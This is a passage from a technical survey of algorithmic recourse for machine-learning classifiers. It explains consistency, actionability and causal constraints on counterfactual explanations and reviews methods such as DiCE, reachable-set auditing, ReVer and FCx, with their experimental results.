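2. Take the first record from the queue and have DiCE propose $k$ counterfactuals. Features that the user has fixed, such as the neighbourhood, stay as they are, but DiCE ignores the denial constraints.
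3. Project each proposal, which means replacing it with the nearest consistent record.
4. Run the classifier on the projected record. Keep the record if it has the wanted label and otherwise put it at the back of the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are at least $k$ results or the queue is empty.
6. If there are more than $k$, build the final set one record at a time, always adding the one that gives the best combined score for closeness and variety.

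Every remaining record is consistent and has the wanted label. It may not be the nearest such record to the original, because step 3 measures distance from DiCE's proposal instead and does not use the label.

Projection is the difficult part. Asael and colleagues use Z3, an SMT solver, which is a tool that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic formulas. Their program first inserts the values of each existing property into each pair rule. Property A, for example, turns the floor-space rule into a condition on the new record alone:

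$$\neg\bigl(\text{type} = \text{Condo} \wedge \text{beds} < 2 \wedge \text{baths} < 2 \wedge \text{sqft} > 1400\bigr).$$

The solver then looks for the closest record that meets all these conditions at once.

Asael and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of features grows. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". To translate the list into rules, give each record one yes/no feature per variable and forbid the only way in which each clause can fail:

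$$\forall t \; \neg\bigl(t.a = 0 \wedge t.b = 0 \wedge t.c = 1\bigr).$$

A record that obeys every rule is then a solution to the whole list, so a fast method for finding consistent records would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The proof uses only one-record rules, so the problem remains hard even without pair rules. The proof also assumes an empty dataset. If the data already obey the rules, any existing record is consistent and the program could copy one. But the copy may have the wrong age or neighbourhood, and when such features are fixed, the problem can be just as hard.

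### Results on four datasets

Asael and colleagues ran the experiment on Adult, the New York housing data, a synthetic tax dataset and a larger census dataset. They generated five counterfactuals for each record and averaged the results over ten records per dataset and ten runs. Their method broke no rules, as its design guarantees, so the informative results are how often DiCE broke them and how much further the consistent counterfactuals were from the original records.

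| Dataset | Rules | DiCE's counterfactuals that broke a rule | Distance compared with DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 | 100% | Less than 10% higher |
| New York housing | 9 | 97.1% | 36–45% lower |
| Tax | 8 | 100% | Less than 10% higher |
| Census | 200 | 55.9% | About 31% higher |

These percentages do not show how many of DiCE's counterfactuals were impossible. The housing rules include the one that excludes ordinary one-bedroom flats, so some of the 97.1 per cent may be ordinary homes. The Census figure is based on 200 rules chosen at random from the 2,566 that the mining program found, and checking all of them could only have raised it. The rules that the researchers wrote by hand are a better guide to how often DiCE produces something absurd. Its counterfactuals broke an average of 0.82 of these rules on Adult and 0.33 on the housing data.

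On the Adult dataset, the researchers also tested methods from the CARLA software library that are meant to produce plausible counterfactuals. Four of these methods each found counterfactuals for three to ten of the ten records, and every counterfactual broke at least one rule. The researchers counted only records with correct one-hot encoding, so encoding errors do not explain these violations. Each method's counterfactuals broke 3.5 to 4.1 rules on average, hardly fewer than DiCE's 4.2, even though two of the four methods first learn a model of the data. This is good evidence that plausibility does not ensure consistency, though it comes from about thirty counterfactuals on one dataset.

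Adding the rules lowered the distance on the housing data. Extra rules cannot bring the nearest counterfactuals closer, so DiCE was not finding the nearest ones without them. Asael and colleagues say that DiCE moves too far and ends up at feature combinations the rules forbid. The table therefore compares distances from two imperfect searches, and the rules' true effect on the distance could be larger or smaller than it shows.

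Most of the 31 per cent increase on Census comes from requiring each projected record to differ substantially from earlier ones in at least two features. Without this requirement, the increase is 9 per cent, but the counterfactuals are more alike.

A simpler way to obey the rules is to return the nearest real record that matches the fixed features. This failed in 10 to 20 per cent of cases with fixed features. Where it succeeded on Adult, Census and the housing data, the record was 63 to 197 per cent further from the original input than the solver's counterfactual.

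The solver's disadvantage is speed. On Census, a plain version that rebuilt all the conditions for every projection took 18,871 seconds (more than five hours). Building the conditions once and reusing them cut this to 301 seconds, after a one-off preparation of 6,168 seconds. Another version skips existing records that cannot cause a conflict, such as houses when the new record must remain a condo. On Census, this removed 96.5 per cent of more than seven million conditions, and the search took 334 seconds with no preparation. Across the four datasets, the faster versions took 1.1 to 10.5 times as long as DiCE.

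## Actionability: which changes a person can make

A record can satisfy every consistency constraint and still require a change the person cannot make. Ustun and colleagues found an example in a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, where one feature records whether the person has ever defaulted on a loan. If a woman defaulted once, fifteen years ago, changing that entry from yes to no produces a consistent record, since plenty of people have never defaulted, but she cannot undo the default. When the researchers audited classifiers trained on these data, they traced the lack of recourse to this feature. A lender could replace it with whether the person has defaulted recently, which she can change by keeping up her payments.

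Since the altered record is impossible only for someone who has already defaulted, excluding it takes an actionability constraint.

### Actions and reachable sets

Ustun and colleagues write a change as an action, which is a list of the amounts to add to each feature. In the loan example, the action (10,000, 3,000) takes an applicant from a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 to 85,000 and 28,000. The action set $A(x)$ contains every action open to a person with record $x$, including doing nothing. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, work with the reachable set, which contains every record she can get to:

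$$R(x) = \{\,x + a : a \in A(x)\,\}.$$

She has recourse if the classifier gives at least one record in this set the label she wants. Otherwise her prediction is fixed, which means nothing she does will change the decision as long as the lender keeps the model.

In practice, people specify an action set by listing conditions. In the examples below, which come from Kothari and colleagues, $x$ is the current value and $a$ is the change.

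| Type of rule | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | The number of dependants stays the same | $a = 0$ |
| One-directional | "Has applied before" can go from 0 to 1 but not back | $a \geq 0$ |
| Whole-number | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts | $x + a \in \{0, 1, \dots, 10\}$ |
| Encoding-preserving | Exactly one of "married" and "single" is 1 | $(x_1 + a_1) + (x_2 + a_2) = 1$ |
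| Linking several features | People who are not employed work zero hours | An inequality, explained below |

Even the simplest rule can be wrong, because a person's number of children, for example, can change. Some of these rules are also consistency constraints, which hold whatever the person's earlier record was. For example, a person cannot be both married and single. Kothari and colleagues put all these rules in the action set, along with consequence rules, such as the rule that a person gets older as their account history gets longer. Their reachable sets therefore contain only feasible records.

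If a solver ignores the rule that some features must be whole numbers, it can report recourse that does not exist. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features. The first is either 0 or 1, the second runs from 0 to 10, and raising the first by 1 lowers the second by 10. The classifier approves anyone whose first feature is at least 0.5. If someone has the values 0 and 7, a solver that allows fractions can move her to 0.5 and 2, which gets her approved. In reality, her first feature can only rise to 1, which would lower her second to −3. That is below the minimum of 0, so she has no recourse.

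### How far can a feature move?

Limits on how far each feature can change can determine whether everyone has recourse. Ustun and colleagues prove that if features have no limits, a linear classifier gives everyone recourse as long as it uses at least one feature that people can change. For example, a large enough increase in salary could offset all the other features. If all features have limits and at least one is immutable, some people may have no recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) extends both results to models that predict from labelled examples supplied with each query.

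The 60-year-old applicant from the earlier loan example is 275,000 points short. Suppose an auditor assumes that nobody can earn more than 150,000 or save more than 50,000. At those limits, she can gain 75,000 points from her salary and 125,000 from her savings, so the auditor concludes that she has no recourse. A savings limit of 65,000 would reverse that conclusion. Ustun and colleagues recommend setting loose limits, so that a low guess does not make recourse look impossible, and using a measure of difficulty to identify drastic changes.

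They measure difficulty by how many percentiles a person has to move, compared with everyone else, on the feature she has to change most. On the credit-card data, they trained several classifiers with increasing penalties for relying on many features. The error rate hardly changed, but fewer people had recourse, and the median difficulty for those who did rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. In another experiment, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median difficulty for young adults was then 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when they were included.

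A feasible change can still be bad advice. In that second experiment, the researchers let every feature change except age and number of dependants. For a 28-year-old with no payments 60 to 89 days late, one of the changes their program listed was to have one such late payment.

### An inequality the wrong way round

Solvers for these problems need rules in the form of linear inequalities. Take the rule that people who are not employed work zero hours. Let $e$ be 1 for someone with a job and 0 for someone without, and let $h$ be her weekly hours, which cannot exceed 168. The rule becomes

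$$h \leq 168\,e.$$

If $e = 0$, the hours must be zero. If $e = 1$, they can be anything up to 168, so the rule excludes nothing.

Kothari and colleagues print this rule with the variables apparently reversed, as $e \leq 168\,h$. The two versions disagree about two kinds of record:

| Employed | Weekly hours | $h \leq 168\,e$ | $e \leq 168\,h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| No | 40 | Forbidden | Allowed |
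| Yes | 40 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | 0 | Allowed | Forbidden |

The reversed version allows a person with no job to work 40 hours a week. It also excludes an employee with zero hours, such as someone on parental leave, whom the rule in words allows. Lawless and colleagues repeat the reversed inequality. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) correctly write the same kind of rule for savings, capping the balance at a very large number times the indicator for having a savings account.

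None of the datasets in these papers' experiments records working hours, so the reversed rule does not affect their results. But a solver would accept it, and an auditor could then count "not employed, 40 hours" as a way to get a loan.

### Two features and 42 refusals

Kothari and colleagues illustrate fixed predictions, which a person cannot change through any action available to her, with a dataset of 150 people and two yes/no features. One feature records whether someone has applied for a loan before, and the other records whether she is 60 or over. Each can change from no to yes but not back.

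| Applied before | 60 or over | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate decision | Reachable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 10 | Approve | All four |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 11 | Approve | (0,1) and (1,1) |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 12 | Approve | (1,0) and (1,1) |
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 27 | Refuse | (1,1) only |

The most accurate classifier predicts the majority outcome in each row, so it refuses all 42 people at (1,1), who have applied before and are 60 or older. In their nearest counterfactuals, they had never applied before or were under 60. Both records are consistent, and 36 and 37 people in the data have them, respectively. But the 42 people cannot undo an earlier application or become younger, so they cannot change their predictions.

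Fifteen of the 42 would have repaid. A real lender would have trouble discovering this because, as Kothari and colleagues point out, lenders see whether someone repays only if they approve the loan.

Because these people cannot change their records, the only way to give them recourse is to approve them as they are. The classifier would then make 27 mistakes about this group instead of 15, and its overall accuracy would fall from 68 to 60 per cent. Removing either feature would have the same effect, because most people over 60 and most people who had applied before repaid, so the most accurate classifier that uses only one of the two features approves everyone.

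### Listing every reachable record

In this example, an auditor can see at a glance that the 42 people have no recourse. With dozens of features, she needs a program. Kothari and colleagues build each reachable set as follows:

1. Start a list with the person's own record.
2. Have an integer-programming solver find the smallest allowed action other than doing nothing.
3. Add the resulting record to the list, and add a condition that stops the solver from returning the same action again.
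4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solver proves that no actions remain.

The auditor then runs the classifier on every record in the list. Building the list does not involve the classifier, so she can reuse it to test other models.

The lists can become enormous, so the program splits the features into groups so that no rule connects features in different groups. Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset from the data-science website Kaggle, has three columns for whether monthly income reaches 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000, and five for the share of available credit a person is using. The income columns must be consistent, since nobody earns at least 5,000 but less than 3,000. The credit columns must also be consistent, but no rule links the two groups. Someone in the lowest income band and the highest credit-use band can reach four income settings and six credit settings. The program lists these ten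 settings separately and combines them into 24 records. With ten groups of four settings each, it would list 40 settings instead of more than a million records.

A partial list of the records a person could reach is enough to show that she has recourse if one of them is approved, but it cannot show that she has none, because a record missing from the list might be approved. The same limit applies to any search that stops early, looks only at records in the data, or generates some candidates and filters out the impossible ones.

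Listing every allowed change is one way to prove that none is sufficient. Ustun and colleagues instead give the solver the classifier's formula along with the rules. For the 40-year-old loan applicant, the solver must find allowed changes that add at least 25,000 points or prove that none exist. This took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments, but it requires a linear classifier. Listing works with any classifier, but only if each feature has a limited number of values, which is why the income columns use bands.

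An auditor can sometimes confirm that a person is able to reach an approval without running the classifier. Suppose her reachable set contains the records of 20 people in the data who repaid their loans. If the classifier wrongly refuses fewer than 20 people who repaid overall, it must approve at least one of those 20 records, which she can reach. In the two-feature example, the reachable set of the 42 people contains 15 who repaid, so this guarantee requires the classifier to wrongly refuse at most 14. The most accurate classifier refuses 15.

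### Loopholes and blindspots

Kothari and colleagues describe two ways a program that recommends actions can fail. A loophole is a recommended action that breaks a rule, such as adding five years to a person's account history without making her older. A blindspot occurs when the program finds no action to recommend even though the person has recourse.

Loopholes are more dangerous than blindspots because the program appears to have worked but gives the customer impossible advice. With a blindspot, the user at least knows that something went wrong. DiCE, for example, prints an error message and suggests trying other settings, but the user cannot tell whether the search failed or the customer has no recourse.

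Kothari and colleagues (2024) compared complete reachable sets with the output of DiCE and of the software by Ustun and colleagues. They used three datasets: Give Me Some Credit, a German credit dataset, and HELOC, FICO's home-loan data. The figures below are percentages of the people each classifier refused.

| Dataset and classifier | No recourse | Loopholes, Ustun and colleagues | Loopholes, DiCE | Blindspots, DiCE |
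|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 21.0 |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.3 | n/a | 29.5 | 19.8 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| German credit, random forest | 28.6 | n/a | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2 | n/a | 57.7 | 2.3 |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier. The software by Ustun and colleagues cannot handle random forests, which combine many decision trees. Across all tests, including some with a third type of classifier, loopholes affected 2.2 to 57.7 per cent of refused people. Both programs can enforce rules about single features, so the loopholes came from rules that link several features.

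On HELOC with logistic regression, 77.8 per cent of refused people had recourse. Excluding loopholes, which are recommendations that are impossible to follow, the software by Ustun and colleagues gave usable advice to 44.8 per cent of refused people and DiCE to 23.2 per cent. Most people who received loopholes did have a real option. The software by Ustun and colleagues gave loopholes to 41.1 per cent of refused people, and only 8.1 per cent of refused people both received one and had no recourse.

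Recourse can seem to exist when the rules are too simple. On the same data, the software by Ustun and colleagues found an action for 99.9 per cent of refused people when the rules covered only immutable features, whole numbers and limits. Adding one-directional rules lowered this to 85.9 per cent, and the complete set of rules lowered it to 77.8 per cent. The paper's main text gives the figure of about 99 per cent for a test with one-directional rules, but the appendix shows that it comes from the simpler set. The main text also attributes the lack of recourse to the more complex rules, although one-directional rules alone account for about 14 of the 22 percentage points.

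The percentages of people without recourse may be too low or too high. Kothari and colleagues say they used only indisputable rules that apply to everyone. If so, accounting for personal circumstances would only add to the number without recourse. In a test on partly synthetic loan data, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that very few people got a valid recommendation when each could change only one or two features and the result had to be plausible. Without the plausibility requirement, most people got one, though the recommended changes took more effort. But some of Kothari and colleagues' rules are open to dispute. For the German data, they treat the size and length of the loan as fixed, whereas Ustun and colleagues had suggested asking for a smaller loan over a shorter period. Allowing this could give some of those people recourse.

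The percentage of refused people without recourse also depends on the particular classifier. On HELOC, Kothari and colleagues found that boosted trees, another way of combining decision trees, left 22.3 per cent without recourse. They recommended boosted trees over the random forest, which was about as accurate but left 31.3 per cent without recourse. Cheon and colleagues later reported the same rates for logistic regression and the random forest on these data, but 53.1 per cent for boosted trees, which would reverse the recommendation. A lender therefore has to audit the exact model it plans to use.

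### Which features would help?

Many lenders explain a refusal by using tools such as SHAP and LIME to list the features that contributed most to it. Cheon and colleagues propose instead listing the features that a person could change to get a better decision. They define a feature's responsiveness score as the share of a person's possible changes to that feature that would get her the decision she wants.

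In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. She would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough by itself, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it. The score counts every possible change equally, even though paying off two loans may be much harder than paying off one, so 2/3 is not her chance of success.

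On the HELOC dataset with logistic regression, 41.0 per cent of refused applicants could get approved by changing a single feature, and 36.8 per cent had to change at least two together. SHAP and LIME each listed the four most important features for every refused applicant. In 77.3 per cent of SHAP's lists and 92.7 per cent of LIME's, none of the four features would have helped if changed alone. Removing immutable features from SHAP's lists lowered its figure only to 70.3 per cent.

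Naming a helpful feature may not be enough. One person in the Give Me Some Credit data was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The classifier would have approved her at 66 per cent, but not at 55. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have been approved only if she earned at least 581 less. Both changes are feasible, but people would be unlikely to guess them from a list of features.

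When nothing a person can change would alter the prediction, Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation and alert the developers or regulators. Alerting them makes sense, but the person still needs the explanation to contest the decision.

### Groups in which nobody has recourse

An audit of existing records cannot find a problem that affects only future applicants. Lawless and colleagues therefore search for confined regions, which are ranges of feature values within which every possible person has a fixed prediction. A confined region might, for example, cover men aged 21 to 25.

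ReVer uses Farkas' lemma, the theorem that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction. For example, no number satisfies both $x \leq 2$ and $-x \leq -3$, and adding the two gives $0 \leq -1$. ReVer has a solver choose a region and the weights at the same time, so that the weights prove that nobody in the region can get the decision they want. It works only for linear classifiers.

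In a test of ReVer, the HELOC dataset was split into 155 groups of people with the same immutable features. In 91.6 per cent of the groups, everyone in the training data had recourse, but ReVer could confirm recourse for every possible person in only 54.2 per cent. In the 37.4 per cent that made up the difference, at least one possible person had a fixed prediction. Such a person appeared in the test data for only 1.9 per cent of the groups. ReVer covers every combination of values that the rules allow, including many that may never occur among real applicants.

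Because ReVer needs no data about people, outsiders can use it on any linear model whose formula is public. Lawless and colleagues tested a risk score for criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania, which adds up points for 37 features and classes anyone under five points as low-risk. They held age and sex fixed and let every other feature change, including the current conviction and the entire criminal record. With ReVer, they found two groups whose members can never be classed as low-risk, one of which is men aged 21 to 25.

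### Testing a sample instead

When features such as income can take any value, an auditor cannot list every record a person could reach. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, instead draw reachable records at random and run the classifier on each. If at least 10 per cent of reachable records would change the decision, the chance that 29 draws miss them all is at most $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7 per cent. After 29 draws that leave the decision unchanged, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 10 per cent of reachable records would change it, but not that none would.

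The researchers applied this to a model that predicts whether people released from prison in New York State will be arrested again within three years. They let each person's past arrests fall to zero, with past felonies and other counts falling to match. This tests whether the model would still predict an arrest for someone of the same age with a clean record. It does not produce advice, because nobody can change their past arrests.

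Of the people with an unfavourable prediction, 17.3 per cent had one that the study counts as fixed, meaning that fewer than 1 per cent of reachable records change it. Some of these people may therefore still have been able to change their prediction. The study then relaxed one rule at a time to find the cause. Letting age at release or the entry for drug abuse change made the most difference, which suggests that the model relies heavily on those features.

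When the aim is to stop people from changing a decision, simplified rules can also make a model look harder to fool than it is. In a test on Twitter accounts, the researchers looked for a model that bots could not fool by adjusting their profiles. With a simplified approximation of the reachable sets, the chosen model seemed impossible to fool, but under the full rules, bots could change 57.1 per cent of its predictions.

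Newer methods still focus on rules about single features. *ElliCE* (2026) supports immutable features and a permitted range for each of the others. *CERBO* (2026) provides statistical guarantees of recourse for boosted trees, but only if each feature can change independently of the rest. It would need an extension to handle a categorical feature encoded in several columns, or a change in one feature that causes a change in another.

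## Consequences: what else changes when one feature changes

Suppose that nobody can hold a doctorate before the age of 25. As a denial constraint, this rule is

$$\forall t \; \neg\bigl(t.\text{education} = \text{Doctorate} \wedge t.\text{age} < 25\bigr).$$

A search gives a 22-year-old a doctorate but leaves her age unchanged, which breaks a constraint against that combination. Raising her age to 25 or removing the doctorate would fix the record, and the constraint gives no reason to prefer either repair. The choice matters a lot to her, because the first repair leaves her with advice to spend three years getting a doctorate and the second leaves her with no advice.

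A program that moves each record to the nearest consistent one, as the method of Asael and colleagues does, makes whichever change adds less distance. If the median absolute deviation of age is ten years, as in the loan example, adding three years to the age adds 0.3 to the distance and changing the degree adds 1, so the program raises the age. If the deviation were two years, the same three years would add 1.5, and the program would remove the doctorate instead. The choice therefore depends on how much applicants differ in age, which has nothing to do with how long a doctorate takes.

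The constraint also misses some impossible changes. A 40-year-old who gains a doctorate without getting older satisfies it, along with any actionability constraint that lets education rise and age stay the same. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) makes this point about a master's degree. Excluding the change requires a consequence rule that anyone who gains a degree also gets older. The rule applies in only one direction, because people can get older without gaining a degree.

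### Equations for salary and savings

Researchers often write consequence rules as a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per feature, that compute each feature from its direct causes and a remainder for everything the data leave out. Karimi and colleagues use two equations for their loan applicant:

$$\text{salary} := U_1, \qquad \text{balance} := 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U_2.$$

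The sign $:=$ shows the direction of causation. One could use algebra to solve the second equation for salary, but depositing money in an account does not raise anyone's salary.

An intervention replaces the equation for one feature with a chosen value and leaves the other equations in force. Predicting what it does for a particular person takes three steps, shown here for a salary of 85,000:

1. Work out the remainders from her current record. She earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, so $U_2 = 25{,}000 - 22{,}500 = 2{,}500$.
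2. Replace the salary equation with $\text{salary} := 85{,}000$.
3. Recompute the balance, which becomes $25{,}500 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$.

As before, these values are just enough for approval. Each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and another 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points through her savings. She is 25,000 points short, so she needs a raise of 25,000/2.5 = $10,000. A search that treats the features as independent counts only the direct point, so its result is a raise of $25,000 or an extra $5,000 in savings.

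The paper's arithmetic is correct, except that a raise of 10,000 on 75,000 is 13.3 per cent, not 14. It is less clear whether the raise is easier than saving another 5,000. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range and count only the changes the applicant makes herself, so they leave out the savings that follow from the raise. By that measure, they find saving the 5,000 about twice as hard as getting the raise. Dividing instead by the median absolute deviations from the earlier loan example, 20,000 for salary and 10,000 for balance, gives 0.5 for both.

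The model also leaves out time. Someone who saves 30 per cent of a 75,000 salary puts aside 22,500 a year, so she would have the missing 5,000 in less than three months without a raise. The equation instead ties her balance to her salary, so the balance doesn't grow unless her salary does.

### Side effects that undo the advice

Ignoring consequences makes the advice in the loan example too demanding, but it can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that wants a better rice harvest and can choose where to plant. A counterfactual that changes only altitude might recommend a higher field. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the higher field is also colder, and the predicted harvest may not improve.

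Some actions cut the link between two features, while others leave it in place. If the team built a heated greenhouse, the temperature inside would no longer depend on altitude. But if the loan applicant borrows 5,000 from her family, she can keep saving part of her salary, so the 5,000 adds to the balance her salary produces. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which kind of action each feature allows, because the equations alone don't determine this.

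Causal models also distinguish features that never change from features that a person cannot change directly. A person cannot set her credit score directly, but it may rise when she earns or saves more. An actionability constraint that fixes the score would wrongly exclude every action that affects it. If a feature must stay the same, the program also has to block changes to anything that causes it.

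Karimi and colleagues tried their causal search on four features of the German credit data, with equations they estimated by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for a loan of 1,938 over 24 months, a search that ignored causes recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and asking for 800 less, which by the fitted equations would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 refused people, recommendations that ignored causes took on average 39 per cent more effort than causal ones with logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree.

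The causal search can choose any action available to the other search, including holding every remaining feature in place, so its best option will always require the same effort or less. Any reduction in effort also depends on the fitted equations being accurate. For example, a bank might grant the smaller loan and still set the term at 24 months.

### When nobody knows the equations

The main objection to causal models is that people rarely know the true one, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge. In the loan example, the result depends on the assumption that the applicant saves 30 per cent of her raise. The table shows what happens if she saves a different share.

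| Share of the raise saved | Raise needed for approval | Score after a raise of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25,000 | −15,000 |
| 10% | 16,667 | −10,000 |
| 20% | 12,500 | −5,000 |
| 30% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 40% | 8,333 | 5,000 |

If she saves slightly less than 30 per cent, she gets her raise, applies again and is refused again. Treating the features as independent amounts to assuming the first row, so it does not avoid the problem. That assumption happens to be safe here, because a raise of 25,000 is enough as long as it does not shrink her savings, but it is the one that fails in the rice example.

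Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever data they have. Their proof uses three features, but an example with two shows why. Suppose that half of the people who take a budgeting course become good savers, and so do half of the people who don't take it, even in a randomised trial. The course might change nobody, or it might turn every would-be bad saver into a good one and every would-be good saver into a bad one. Both explanations predict the same trial results, but they disagree about whether the course would have helped a bad saver who didn't take it. It would certainly have helped her if the second explanation is true, but not if the first is.

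Cautious advice can still be possible without an exact equation. The raise of 25,000 is safe for anyone whose savings would not fall, and we can know that savings would not fall without knowing the exact equation for them.

### Working with partial or uncertain knowledge

Mahajan and colleagues propose using whatever causal knowledge is available. For a feature $v$ whose causes are known, they replace the usual distance from the original value with

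$$\text{dist}\bigl(x'_v,\; f_v(\text{the causes of } v \text{ in } x')\bigr),$$

where $f_v$ predicts the feature from its causes. The search then penalises a balance that does not fit the new salary, instead of one that differs from the old balance. Features with no known causes keep the ordinary distance.

Karimi and colleagues object that this loses information about the individual. The loan applicant's balance is 2,500 higher than the formula predicts from her salary. At a salary of 85,000, she would actually have 28,000, but the formula predicts 25,500, so her true balance would be penalised. A record that fits the formula exactly reaches approval only at a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 27,000, so the recommended raise would be 15,000 instead of 10,000. The penalty also discourages direct changes to any feature with a known cause. If she borrowed 5,000 from her family, her balance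 would fit her salary less well, and the search would penalise that option.

When even the formula is missing, Mahajan and colleagues use simple rules, such as that age cannot fall or that more education requires a higher age. They also let people label counterfactuals as feasible or not, and train the counterfactual generator on these labels. In a test on the Adult census data, they selected the records so that high earners tended to be young, which made a search likely to lower people's ages. A method that kept counterfactuals close to the data satisfied the rules only about 40 per cent of the time, and all the new methods did better. After 100 labels, the generator trained on feedback satisfied the age rule nearly 80 per cent of the time.

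That is a small benefit for a rule anyone can write in one line. Labels are more useful for personal limits that are hard to list in advance, such as a user's family ties to a city.

Another response is to allow for uncertainty in the equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues average over many equations that fit the data, weighting each by how well it fits, and accept an action only if

$$\mathbb{E}[h] \geq 0.5 + \gamma \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[h]}.$$

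Here $h$ is the classifier's approval score after the action, and a larger $\gamma$ requires a wider safety margin. For the loan applicant, doubt about her saving habits would push the recommended raise above 10,000. The other method estimates the average effect on similar people without assuming a form for the equations. In the budgeting example, it would predict that half of them end up as good savers, which is all the trial can establish. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, relying on a single best guess at the equations often produced advice that failed or required larger changes than necessary.

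Both methods still need the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. This requirement remains common. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) assumes that the whole causal model is available and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work, while *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) studies that uncertainty.

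A model that describes the applicant correctly today may be out of date when she reapplies. Her extra 2,500 might have been a birthday present that she has since spent. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore allow such hidden circumstances to change between decisions. They also develop methods that learn from records of the same people before and after they act. Such records are harder to collect than data from a single point in time, but they bear directly on what will happen if an applicant follows the advice.

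### FCx: rules inferred from the data

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines hand-written rules with relations inferred from the dataset. The hand-written rules are the same kind that Mahajan and colleagues use: age cannot fall, and more education requires a higher age. FCx infers the relations with the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of features and removes a link if the two features are statistically independent once certain others are held constant. It then adds arrowheads where the pattern of independence determines a direction.

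FCx generates counterfactuals with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a few numbers and builds a new record from them. Training penalizes counterfactuals that miss the desired label, change the record too much, change too many features, fall in a sparse region of the data, break a written rule or depart from the inferred relations. A further penalty keeps the compressed numbers well spread. The program copies features such as race from the original record, so they stay fixed.

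Markou and colleagues trained separate versions of FCx for the one-feature rule and the two-feature rule. On the law-school data, the rules concern entrance-exam score and school tier instead of age and education. Every counterfactual from FCx had the desired label. The table compares the percentage that obeyed the written rule with the percentage Markou and colleagues got when they ran the method of Mahajan and colleagues themselves.

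| Dataset | One-feature rule, FCx | One-feature rule, Mahajan and colleagues | Two-feature rule, FCx | Two-feature rule, Mahajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.9 | 65.4 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Census | 94.0 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 74.4 |
| Law school | 93.3 | 88.6 | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Folktables (newer census data) | 91.0 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 68.0 |

These are clear improvements, but FCx does not guarantee feasibility, although Markou and colleagues say it does. On Adult, a quarter of the counterfactuals from the one-feature version made people younger. A penalty only discourages violations, and the network may still produce one if that improves another part of its objective. A program could enforce the age rule exactly by resetting any lower age to the original and running the classifier again.

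The inferred relations seem to help a little. Adding them to the otherwise complete two-feature version raised the share of counterfactuals that satisfied the written rule by two to three percentage points on three datasets and by 13 on Folktables. But this share measures only whether counterfactuals satisfy a rule that people had already supplied. Markou and colleagues never compare the inferred graph with a true one. When they vary the significance threshold for keeping links in the graph, the feasibility scores hardly change. They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the scores are insensitive to errors in the graph.

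FCx's use of the graph creates further problems. It penalises covariance (how far two features rise and fall together) between unlinked features and requires a minimum covariance between linked ones. Covariance is the same in both directions, so the penalty ignores the direction of any arrows the PC algorithm has found. The formula as printed also requires linked features to rise and fall together, which would penalise altitude and temperature, since temperature falls as altitude rises. The penalty also treats features without a direct link as unrelated, even if one affects the other through a third. If salary raises savings and savings raise a credit score, then salary and credit score should move together, but the penalty discourages this.

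Better use of the graph would not remove the limits of learning it from data. The PC algorithm cannot tell from salary and savings alone which causes the other, because a correlation fits both directions. With more features it can sometimes find the direction, provided that the statistical tests are right and no unrecorded feature affects several recorded ones. Even a correct graph lacks the equations needed to guarantee recourse for an individual. The Adult dataset contains one record per person, so it does not show anyone aging, and Mahajan and colleagues note that a program cannot learn from data alone that age only rises. Causal discovery can suggest relations for an expert to check, but it cannot guarantee that a change is feasible.

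### Enforcing the rules while generating records

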